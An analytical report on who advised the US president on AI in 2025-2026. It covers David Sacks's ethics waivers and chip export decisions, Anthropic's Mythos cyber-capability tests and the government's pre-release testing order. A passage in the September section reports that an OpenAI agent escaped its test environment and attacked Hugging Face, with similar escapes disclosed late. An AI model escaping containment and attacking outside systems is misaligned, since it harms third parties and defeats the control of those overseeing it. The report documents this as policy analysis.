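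An official with a disqualifying interest can sell it, stay out of the matter, or get a waiver. For the usual waiver, the official must fully disclose the interest, and the person responsible for the appointment must decide in advance and in writing that it is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the integrity of the official's work. Advisory committee members can get a waiver more easily, if the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. Standing exemptions cover diversified mutual funds and small holdings of publicly traded shares, among other interests, but usually not stakes in venture funds.

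Special government employees, who may serve no more than 130 days in any 365, are not exempt from section 208. But a private firm can keep paying them while they work for the government, and their financial disclosures are often confidential.

### An AI investor and a chip export rule

Suppose a White House adviser with a stake in a venture fund wants to help the Commerce Department rewrite its limits on chip exports. One such rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), tightened limits from a year earlier. It scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, then its leading AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then made the H20 for the Chinese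 market, which scores about 2,370, just below a lower cut-off of 2,400.

Changing one number in such a rule can open or close a market for one company's product. The rule applies to the makers and sellers of advanced chips. They are about as identifiable a class as meat packers, so the rule is a particular matter. Whether the adviser may work on it depends on what the fund owns.

| The fund's holding | Direct and predictable effect? |
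|---|---|
| A chip designer that sells to China | Yes, because the rule decides what it may sell |
| A data-centre company that buys the same chips at home | Arguable; fewer exports could mean cheaper chips for American buyers |
| A start-up that uses AI to draft contracts | Probably not; it would gain only if computing in general became cheaper |

An adviser whose portfolio includes the chip designer can't work on the limits unless he gets a waiver. Suppose he owns 2% of a fund that has $30 million in the designer, which makes his share $600,000. If looser limits raised the designer's value by a quarter, he would gain about $150,000. The ban applies however small the gain is, but the size matters when the White House considers a waiver. If his investments total $200 million, a White House lawyer could truthfully write that the $600,000 interest is 0.3% of them.

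That percentage may also leave out the larger part of his incentive. Partners who run a venture fund commonly keep a fifth of its profits. The fund gains $7.5 million here, and a fifth of that is $1.5 million. If the adviser is one of three partners who split that amount, the change is worth up to another $500,000 to him. A lawyer deciding on the waiver would have to consider both sums and the adviser's influence over the number in the rule.

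### What Sacks sold and what he kept

On 9 December 2024, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Selection of an “AI Czar” Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* warned that Sacks's appointment gave private business another way to benefit from government authority. Press reports that month suggested that the job had shrunk because Sacks did not want to leave Craft or work for the government full time. Sacks wrote on X that he wanted to split his time evenly between Washington and Silicon Valley.

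White House lawyers issued two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. The crypto waiver is dated 5 March 2025, and the White House posted the AI waiver online on 13 June.

| | Crypto | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sold, or being sold | More than $200 million by Sacks and Craft, at least $85 million of it his own | Holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, among others |
| Kept | Stakes in private digital-asset companies, and in funds that held or might later hold digital assets | Stakes, mostly through Craft, in hundreds of companies that make or use AI |

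*U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that Sacks sold coins including Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and kept private stakes in companies including the crypto firms BitGo and Lightning Labs. Axios (2025) said his AI sales covered the companies that build foundation models and the "hyperscalers", which run the largest data centres. These sales were real sacrifices, because shares in xAI were hard for outsiders to buy and AI companies' valuations rose steeply after he sold.

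Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the crypto waiver at length in a letter to the Office of Government Ethics (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The White House lawyers put Sacks's private digital-asset stakes at under 3.8% of his total investment assets. They acknowledged that he could affect the value of his holdings, but found that the holdings met the legal test because they were "not so substantial" that they would probably compromise his work.

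Without knowing Sacks's total assets, outsiders could not convert the 3.8% into dollars. NPR has called him a billionaire, and 3.8% of $1 billion is $38 million. White House counsel David Warrington used nearly the same words in an April 2026 memo for an official on an anti-fraud task force, but that memo included a dollar figure. The official's wife had Amazon stock worth a projected $237,558, NOTUS reported. There is some reason to measure a conflict as a share of wealth, since a billionaire may care less about an extra million dollars than an ordinary official would. But a rule that treats 3.8% of any fortune as harmless would let the richest advisers keep the largest stakes, including a $38 million holding for someone with $1 billion.

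Warren also asked whether the ethics office had supported the waiver. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI, Crypto Czar* pointed out that Trump had fired the office's director a month before. The White House lawyers wrote that they had consulted the office, as the law requires, but that the decision was theirs. Sacks later said that the office had approved his waivers, but the crypto waiver, as Warren quoted it, supports only the claim that the lawyers consulted the office.

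### The count of 708 investments

On 30 November 2025 The New York Times published an investigation of Sacks by five reporters, who counted 708 investments in technology companies in the financial disclosures. Of these, at least 449 had ties to AI and 20 to crypto. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a group that tracks business influence on government, repeats the figures and names some of Craft's holdings, such as the arms maker Anduril and the coding start-up Replit.

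The reporters looked at how each company described its business as well as its category in Sacks's filings. Hundreds of companies listed there as software or hardware makers advertised themselves as AI firms, sold AI services or had AI in their names. This was a sensible correction, because a reader of the filings alone would have missed most of Sacks's exposure to AI. But by late 2025 nearly every software start-up advertised some use of AI. The count of 449 also treats a tiny stake in a billing program the same as a large one in Anduril, so it shows how widely Sacks's interests were spread but not how much he could gain from any decision.

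The Times also alleged that Sacks had pushed policies that could help his holdings and his friends, including looser chip exports, a large chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, and the GENIUS Act, a 2025 law on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value). According to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of* (2025), one company in his firm's portfolio stood to gain from that law.

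Sacks replied that the Times had "strung together a bunch of anecdotes that don't support the headline". His lawyers, the defamation firm Clare Locke, wrote that he had received ethics letters for both AI and crypto, had sold the required holdings on time, and had done everything the ethics office considered necessary. They called some of the allegations "completely made up". The Times stood by its reporting. On his podcast, Sacks said that selling had cost him a lot of money and that the job was not benefiting him.

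Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, criticized David Sacks's conflict-of-interest waivers. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), she called them "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". In a broadcast version by Allyn (2025), she described them as "basically carte blanche" to influence AI policy.

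"Carte blanche" slightly overstates the crypto waiver, because its main grant covered only matters "of general applicability", such as rules for a whole industry. It would not obviously have let Sacks work on a contract for one of Craft's companies. But his job was to work on industry-wide rules, where most of the money was, so the restriction answers only a small part of Clark's criticism. The Times did not show that Sacks had made a decision in order to enrich himself, and a valid waiver would make most of the alleged conduct lawful. Even so, the White House counsel who granted the crypto waiver worked for the president who wanted Sacks in the job, which lends some support to Clark's complaint that the analysis was not objective.

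His investments also poorly predict some of his positions. Many of Craft's companies buy computing power to run their products, and sending large numbers of scarce chips to the Gulf could have raised their costs. Fewer state AI laws, however, would help almost all of them.

### Counting to 130 days

On 17 September 2025, the 167th business day of Trump's term, Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). If Sacks had worked every business day, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. Craft said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and California to stay below it, and the White House said he counted only the days he worked as czar.

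A year has about 260 weekdays, so someone working half-time would reach the 130-day limit but not exceed it. But the government counts service for any part of a day as a full day, in keeping with a Justice Department opinion described by the Office of Government Ethics. Someone who worked three days a week in Washington and took one official call on each of the other two would reach the limit in six months. Trivial tasks don't count, so the total depends heavily on whether tasks such as texting the president about chip exports are considered trivial.

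The lawmakers had no evidence that Sacks had exceeded the day limit. Even if he had, he might not have broken the law, because the ethics office's guidance lets an official keep part-time status for the rest of the year if the original estimate of days was made in good faith. But the public never saw a count of the days he worked, and a government that relies on such an estimate should be able to produce one.

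Sacks announced in March 2026 that he was no longer a special government employee, after reaching the 130-day limit, according to AI Directory's *David Sacks leaves White House AI crypto role after SGE limit*. If he worked only 130 days in the 14 months after the inauguration, he averaged a little over two days a week as czar. He went on to co-chair the president's science council.

### Sacks's view of AI risk

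Sacks thought the people who warned of catastrophe had made a testable prediction and got it wrong. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote on X that "doomers" had expected a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, the best models from several companies were scoring about the same, and the companies kept overtaking one another. He considered this close to a best case, since no single company would control the technology.

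The danger Sacks talked about most was "Orwellian" AI, which governments use to watch people, censor them or feed them an approved version of the facts. He thought rules written out of fear could help bring this about by putting the state in charge of what models may say. He also thought such rules would favour large companies that can afford the lawyers. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that suited it, after Jack Clark published an essay about being afraid of what the company was building.

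The argument is strongest on competition. If several companies have models of similar strength, one can use its own to find flaws in another's, customers can leave a bad supplier, and one laboratory's mistake is less likely to be irreversible. China would also keep building regardless of what Washington did. And some of the people asking for caution had warned too early before. In March 2023 thousands signed a call for a six-month pause on models stronger than GPT-4, and by 2025 many such models were in ordinary use without a disaster.

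But the scores Sacks cited showed how close the companies were to one another, not how dangerous their models were. If five companies each have a model that can hack into a hospital, patients are no safer than if one company does, and the company that tests for longest may lose customers to the other four. A few months of similar scores also could not rule out faster progress later, as AI took over more of the research. Less than a year after the post, Anthropic was holding back Mythos because of its hacking ability.

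Sacks's optimism matched his financial interests, so Crawford and Sobel's model implies that it should have been given somewhat less weight. But he published his reasons, so anyone could dispute them, which is not true of most advice presidents hear about AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told NPR that Sacks's conflicts bothered him less than "his judgment", and asked where the administration's plans to reduce the risk were.

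### Krishnan, Kratsios and Ball

Sacks had three colleagues with more time for the details. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz who had managed products at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter, became senior policy adviser on AI. He worked with Sacks on selling American AI abroad. Krishnan thought the country should judge its success by market share, meaning how much of the world's AI ran on American chips and models. This gave the administration a measurable target, but market share does not measure how dangerous the AI is.

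Michael Kratsios ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a job that required Senate confirmation. According to Fortune (2024), he had been chief of staff at Thiel Capital, Peter Thiel's investment firm, before he became deputy chief technology officer in Trump's first term. He was later promoted to chief technology officer, then spent the Biden years at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies. His degree is in politics, so he was closer to a policy manager than to the physicists who advised Eisenhower. But he knew how the government worked and had an office with a permanent staff.

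Dean Ball joined that office in April 2025 from a research post at George Mason University and became the AI Action Plan's main staff author. He had opposed California's 2024 bill on frontier models, but he took the possibility of very capable AI seriously. He left in August, a few weeks after the plan came out.

None of these advisers had trained a frontier model. Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios had all worked in or close to venture capital, so Trump was hearing from people who shared much of the same outlook. Ball was the exception, and the plan he drafted contains more about the risks of frontier models than Sacks's posts would suggest.

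### Revoking Biden's order and writing a new plan

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Sacks almost certainly had very little to do with this, because Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel the order, a year before he appointed Sacks. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (order 14179; Winston & Strawn, *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order with Requirements*, 2025). It gave Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser 180 days to produce an action plan. The government received more than 10,000 public comments. On 23 July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, accompanied by executive orders (Sidley Austin, 2025).

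The plan made about 90 recommendations. Almost any adviser to Trump would have made many of them, including quicker permits for data centres, fewer federal rules, more exports, and a ban on government purchases of AI that officials considered "woke". Others are harder to trace to the president. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also recommended research into how models work inside and how to control them, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA.

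The staff probably made the most difference on interpretability research and the testing centre. Trump had never campaigned on interpretability research, and Sacks seldom brought it up. Ball and his colleagues wrote a few paragraphs that preserved the testing centre, even though the administration had just revoked the order under which it began. However, the recommendations were inexpensive and voluntary, and the plan did not propose making companies wait for test results before releasing models.

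### Chips for the Gulf and China

In its last week, the Biden administration had issued a rule that capped exports of AI chips to most of the world, including the Gulf states. Sacks said the rule insulted friendly countries and would push them towards Chinese suppliers. In May 2025, while Trump was touring the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule. During the same trip, the United States and the UAE agreed on a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The press reported planned sales of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

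Some American officials feared that the chips would reach China. Sacks answered that inspectors could visit and count the server racks, since a modern one is eight feet tall and weighs two tons. This is a good answer for the largest racks, but smugglers can more easily move an ordinary eight-chip server, which weighs about 130 kilograms, and a Chinese company can rent time on the chips over the internet without moving anything. A president who heard only Sacks's answer would have thought that inspections solved the problem.

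Trump already wanted Gulf investment, and Nvidia and the cloud companies had lobbied against the Biden rule since before it came out. Sacks probably affected how quickly the administration dropped the rule and what replaced it. He helped negotiate the Emirati deal, and he gave Trump a security argument for a policy Trump liked for commercial reasons, which was that allies who build on American chips won't build on Huawei's.

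China policy changed direction during Sacks's term, so the influence of advisers is easier to look for.

| Date | Decision on sales to China |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The administration blocks the H20 |
| July 2025 | It says it will allow the H20 again |
| August 2025 | Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump allows the much faster H200, for a 25% share |

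Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the July decision by calling the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. By the speed measure used in the export rule, the H20 has about 15% of the H100's performance, so the description was fair for training. But it was misleading for much everyday use, because the H20 moves data in and out of memory about a fifth faster than the H100, and that often determines how quickly a model can answer users. The H200, approved in December, has more than six times the H20's peak speed, so the defence no longer held even for training.

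Sacks supported the sales because he believed Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and their programmers would become loyal to it. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) reported that he was also arguing against tighter limits in Congress in September 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also advised Trump on the question and met with him days before the July reversal. Trump publicly described haggling with Huang over the government's percentage. American negotiators were also using chip sales to bargain with China while it restricted exports of rare earth metals.

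Because so many pressures pushed in the same direction, it is impossible to say how much was due to Sacks. He had failed to prevent the April ban, and the Wall Street Journal reported that in the autumn Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others who opposed the sales persuaded Trump not to offer China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

### The order against state AI laws

The best case for Sacks's influence concerns state AI laws. States had passed more than 100 by the end of 2025, most of them about deepfakes or transparency. House Republicans voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Sacks kept pushing for an executive order, and, according to Michigan Public, the White House shelved the idea the first few times he raised it.

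Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, so he instructed the Justice Department to challenge laws it considered onerous, and other officials to look for ways to withhold federal money. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a national law to replace the state laws.

It is reasonable to give Sacks a good part of the credit or the blame for the order. Others wanted it too. Trump had said in July that he wanted a single federal standard, and OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for months. But Sacks raised the idea several times, saw it shelved, and eventually got it signed despite the political risk to Trump. Bannon and other Trump supporters opposed the order, nearly every senator had voted against the House's version, and Trump had little to lose by waiting.

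## Who advised the US president on AI, April to December 2026

David Sacks stepped down as Trump's AI czar in late March 2026, and Trump did not name a successor until October. In those six months Trump took advice on AI from the Treasury secretary, the chief of staff, the heads of several AI companies, and Sacks, who kept calling him. Much of the argument among these advisers began with test results that Anthropic published on 7 April about a new model, Mythos.

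### What Anthropic reported about Mythos

To break into software, an attacker must find a flaw, called a vulnerability, and build an exploit, a working method of using it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Mythos was far better at both than Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6. In one test, the models had to turn known flaws in part of the Firefox web browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times.

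The researchers also had Mythos search widely used programs for unknown flaws. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old bug that would let a stranger crash a machine over the internet. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had working ones the next morning.

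Outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so naming them would have helped attackers, and the researchers conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". To partly address this, they published hashes (short digital fingerprints) of secret documents and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone could then confirm that the document had existed in April. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August, three months after Trump had to decide what to do.

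Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if that rate held for the rest, they had more than a thousand critical flaws. This was the largest number in the report and also the weakest, because they had been sending reviewers the most serious reports first, and the rate might be lower for the others.

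Anthropic had something to gain from the claim that Mythos was too powerful to sell freely, since it was good advertising. But the company also gave up sales, because only a restricted group could use Mythos at first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase (Anthropic, 2026).

### What other testers found

The British government's AI Security Institute soon reported its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute said it "cannot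 say for sure" whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

This closely resembles the invented hospital test, with the same 30% success rate and lack of defenders. With only ten attempts rather than twenty, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

The press both overstated and understated the caveat. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* said the model "can't reliably" attack hardened networks, although this had not been tested. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, although the word does not appear in the institute's post.

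A less obvious mistake followed in May, when the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. This version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that Mythos appeared to have gained new abilities. But *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that some early tests had used a preliminary version and that Anthropic had given its partners the stronger one on 7 April. An official who relied on the April score in early May would have underestimated a model that companies were already using.

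Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks tested exploiting flaws, and the evidence on finding them was more mixed. Across 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for up to $100 million of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

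Anthropic's main claim therefore held up, more firmly for exploits than for finding flaws. An aide could have told Trump that in one sentence.

### Bessent, Wiles and the draft order

*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the government's response by May. Bessent had run a hedge fund and had no background in software security. But banks are an obvious target for hackers, and the Treasury is responsible for the stability of the financial system, so he had a reason unrelated to AI investment to take Mythos seriously.

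Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, intervened publicly at least once. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Wiles replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Her reply came close to ruling out a licence before Sacks made his call. It also supports The Information's account of her role in AI policy over Axios's report that she was seldom involved.

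Kahn relays a Washington Post account of a fight between departments over who would do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the job for its testing centre, CAISI, and the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves. One argument for the agencies was that CAISI's staff do not necessarily see the classified information that would help them judge a threat. The draft order assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) to lead work on a classified benchmark.

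Most of the draft dealt with the government's own defences. Frazier and Rozenshtein list binding instructions to secure civilian networks and a drive to hire more security staff. The disputed part let developers voluntarily submit a powerful model for review up to 90 days before release, so that officials and "trusted partners" could find and fix flaws first.

The White House was already controlling access to Mythos without any such procedure. It had stopped Anthropic from offering the model to more companies, and it applied less scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Kahn called almost as capable. The difference in scrutiny may have had a technical reason, since GPT-5.5 matched only the preliminary Mythos on Epoch AI's figures and was well behind the version that partners had. Outsiders could not tell whether it did, because there was no published rule. Dean Ball, who had drafted Trump's AI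 plan the year before, called this kind of arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless".

### The calls of 20 and 21 May

Officials had briefed the leading companies on the draft, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured it. Sacks attended official briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the testing framework. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon.

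Sacks called Trump on the Thursday morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", according to one official. Musk and Zuckerberg called around the same time, and others reportedly tried to get Vice President JD Vance's staff to object.

Besides warning about licensing and delay, Sacks worried that a future administration could easily make voluntary review compulsory, according to a Politico story that Kahn summarises. Musk's and Zuckerberg's arguments are less well documented. No one in the main accounts disputes what Mythos could do. Officials wrote the order because of the test results, but the conversations that stopped it were about regulation and competition with China. Trump could follow those subjects without understanding software exploits, so a better technical briefing would probably not have saved the order.

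People close to the events disagree about what caused the cancellation. A source told Axios that the main reason was Trump's dislike of regulation, and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". An official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Sacks "derailed it". Semafor reported that the industry's push succeeded because the callers had allies inside the White House. Each version suits the person giving it. A source who talks of "doomers" would like the cancellation to look like the president's own judgement, and officials who had spent weeks on the text would rather blame an outsider who went around them.

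Most likely, Trump had been going along with his staff without much enthusiasm, and the calls gave him a reason to stop. If he had really wanted the May draft, he could have answered Sacks by pointing to its clause against licensing. His dislike of regulation can't be the whole explanation, because he signed a similar order on 2 June.

It is harder to explain why Sacks changed his own position within days. Frazier and Rozenshtein say some in the AI industry held the same objections, so he may have been passing on what companies told him after they saw the text.

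### From 90 days to 30

White House staff, Sacks and Trump discussed the order again on Monday 1 June, and Trump signed it the next day. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* relies on an unnamed source for its account of Sacks's part in the final text. Judging by the leaked draft, Sacks gained less from the delay than that source claimed.

| What the source credits to Sacks | Leaked May draft | Signed order |
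|---|---|---|
| A shorter period of testing before release | Up to 90 days | 30 days |
| Voluntary participation | Already voluntary | Voluntary |
| A clause ruling out mandatory licensing, which Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council also sought | Already there | The same words |
| Coverage of advanced models only | Already limited to "covered frontier models" | The same limit |

The source may have been describing the whole negotiation. Sacks could have won the other three points earlier, since he had seen the text before it leaked and Axios reported that some officials had pushed for mandatory testing. The licensing clause may also have come from Wiles's public reply to Hassett. But Sacks seems to have gained only the 60 days from the cancelled signing.

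Shortening the review from 90 days to 30 does little about the dangers he reportedly described to Trump, because a future president could make a 30-day review compulsory as easily as a 90-day one. It does help with the complaint about delay. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the newest models would handle tasks about 55% longer after 90 days, compared with 16% longer after 30 days, so a model held back for 90 days would be noticeably dated when released.

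Anthropic's experience suggests that 30 days of early access is too short for software makers to fix flaws before attackers get the same model. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it had been testing the model for about a month, and software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Much of the delay came from checking each report by hand, which could go faster with more staff.

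### Which companies wanted the order

Anthropic and OpenAI supported a review that would apply to their own best models, while the heads of Meta and xAI, whose models would also be covered, reportedly lobbied against it. By the reasoning in Crawford and Sobel's model, the support should count for more than the opposition because it seems to go against the supporters' interests.

The review would conflict only slightly with the interests of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic already needed the White House's agreement to widen access to Mythos, and the White House had no deadline for deciding, so a 90-day procedure could have been an improvement. OpenAI was also restricting its strongest model to approved partners. Both companies had large policy teams and could expect customers to trust a model that the government had examined. A review might also hold back competitors once their models reached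 the same level.

Musk's and Zuckerberg's opposition is easier to explain, because a company trying to catch up loses more from waiting. But xAI had already agreed to let CAISI test its models, so Musk can't have objected to government testing as such, unless he trusted CAISI more than he trusted the NSA and the Treasury. Meta was not on the list of companies with such agreements.

A more practical objection came from an industry source, who told Axios that sharing a model with Washington for 90 days might prevent a company from giving it to allied governments to test. This deserved serious attention from anyone who cared about evidence, because Britain had run the best public test of Mythos by any government.

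The accounts of 20 and 21 May include no call between Trump and Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies supported the order. Trump could have learned something by hearing from both sides.

### The testing framework stays secret

The signed order gave officials 60 days, until Saturday 1 August, to set up the classified benchmark. On Monday 3 August, the White House said it had finished a testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use, or the date when companies would start (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Companies would share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

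*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that only large companies had read the framework, and that officials had largely left out developers of open-source models. Groups from the left and the right jointly asked the White House to publish the framework. A rule that only large companies may read favours them even more than the costly rules Sacks used to complain about, because small developers cannot tell whether it applies to them.

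Officials had good reason to keep part of the framework secret. If the test questions became public, developers could train their models on them, and a list of the tasks that worry the NSA would interest its adversaries. Neither reason explains why officials also withheld the starting date.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In September it received 132 pages, and the government agreed to produce more. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework "very partly". The Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

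### The September warnings and the accord

Over the summer an OpenAI agent, a model working by itself on a task, escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, reports that OpenAI and other companies then disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

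In September Amodei called for slower development of AI, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all backed him. Musk's support is striking because he had reportedly lobbied against a voluntary review four months earlier. The escapes may have changed his mind. A slowdown that applied to every company would also hurt xAI less than a review that delayed only its own models.

Trump largely dismissed the warnings, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Over the weekend of 19 September he promised to appoint an AI czar. Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, saw this as an attempt to counter bad publicity and doubted it would work.

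On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced that the leaders of several companies had signed a voluntary accord. They promised internal and external reviews of their work. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were policing themselves, the Associated Press reported.

The executives had changed Trump's position a little. In May he had refused to sign an order for voluntary government reviews, and in September he asked companies in person to accept reviews of some kind. But he still would not compel them, and a company that signed the accord risked little more than embarrassment if it ignored it.

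News accounts conflict about where Sacks stood. NPR wrote that he had backed Altman's and Amodei's warnings and the idea of a slowdown, but it quotes only a social media post in which he told the tech leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. Read by itself, the post is a challenge, in which Sacks told companies worried about their own models that they could stop building them whenever they liked. He did not say that they should, or that the government should help.

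Sacks's record fits that reading better than it fits NPR's summary. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it, and when Amodei proposed legislation in November 2026, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He apparently did not object to a company slowing down on its own.

The post answers the executives but leaves out their main difficulty. A company that pauses alone loses customers to the others, and competitors that agree to pause together may break antitrust law, so they might need permission for a joint pause. Sacks was right, though, that each company could have delayed a particular model without asking Washington, as Anthropic had done with Mythos in April.

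### Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton already shared Trump's opposition to pausing AI development. In September he had told CNBC that AI was a "national security issue" and that no American should think a pause was a good strategy, because other countries would continue.

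NPR named three other members, and Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, added Vance and Bessent.

| Member | Earlier career | What the member's office has to do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, head | Corporate lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, federal prosecutor | Oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA |
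| Emil Michael, vice chair | Law degree; senior executive at Uber | Runs research and technology policy at the Pentagon, a large buyer of AI |
| Andrew Ferguson | Lawyer; Virginia's solicitor general | Chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue AI companies |
| Scott Kupor | Law degree; managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Sets hiring rules for federal staff, including technical specialists |
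| Scott Bessent | Hedge fund manager | Led much of the response to Mythos |
| JD Vance | Law degree; venture capitalist and senator | Vice president |

Five of the six have law degrees, and none is known for technical work on AI. Clayton comes closest, with a first degree in engineering. This may not matter much for a group whose job is to make departments work together, as long as it gets its evidence from people who can test models. Clayton is well placed to get that evidence because the NSA leads the classified benchmark. Like Jade Leung in Britain, he can take a result from the testers to the head of government with few people in between. But very few people will be able to check what Clayton says, whereas outsiders could check what Leung said because the British institute publishes many of its results.

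The members' financial interests are a smaller problem than Sacks's investments were. Clayton, Michael, Ferguson, Kupor and Bessent hold posts that need Senate confirmation, so they must file public financial disclosures. The criminal law on conflicts of interest also applies to them full-time, though Vance is exempt from it. Kupor's former firm invests heavily in AI and lobbied for the order against state AI laws, and a former partner can keep a firm's outlook after selling his stake.

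Their departments' interests may affect the advice more. Michael's department wants to use powerful models as well as guard against them, and a strict review could delay its suppliers. Ferguson is the only member whose office routinely protects consumers from companies. The group includes no scientists and nobody from CAISI.

At a meeting on 12 November the members discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Constantin adds that they looked for ways to let banks, energy firms and emergency services report attacks without legal risk. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire in December. Incident reporting was a sensible place to start, after a summer in which companies had taken months to admit that their agents had escaped. But officials would learn of failures only after they happened, so reporting would not replace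 testing before release.

### Who the government's testers report to

While the Force was starting work, CAISI was becoming less independent of the White House. In April, the month of the Mythos announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to help manage the centre. Reuters reported that under the October plan, three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

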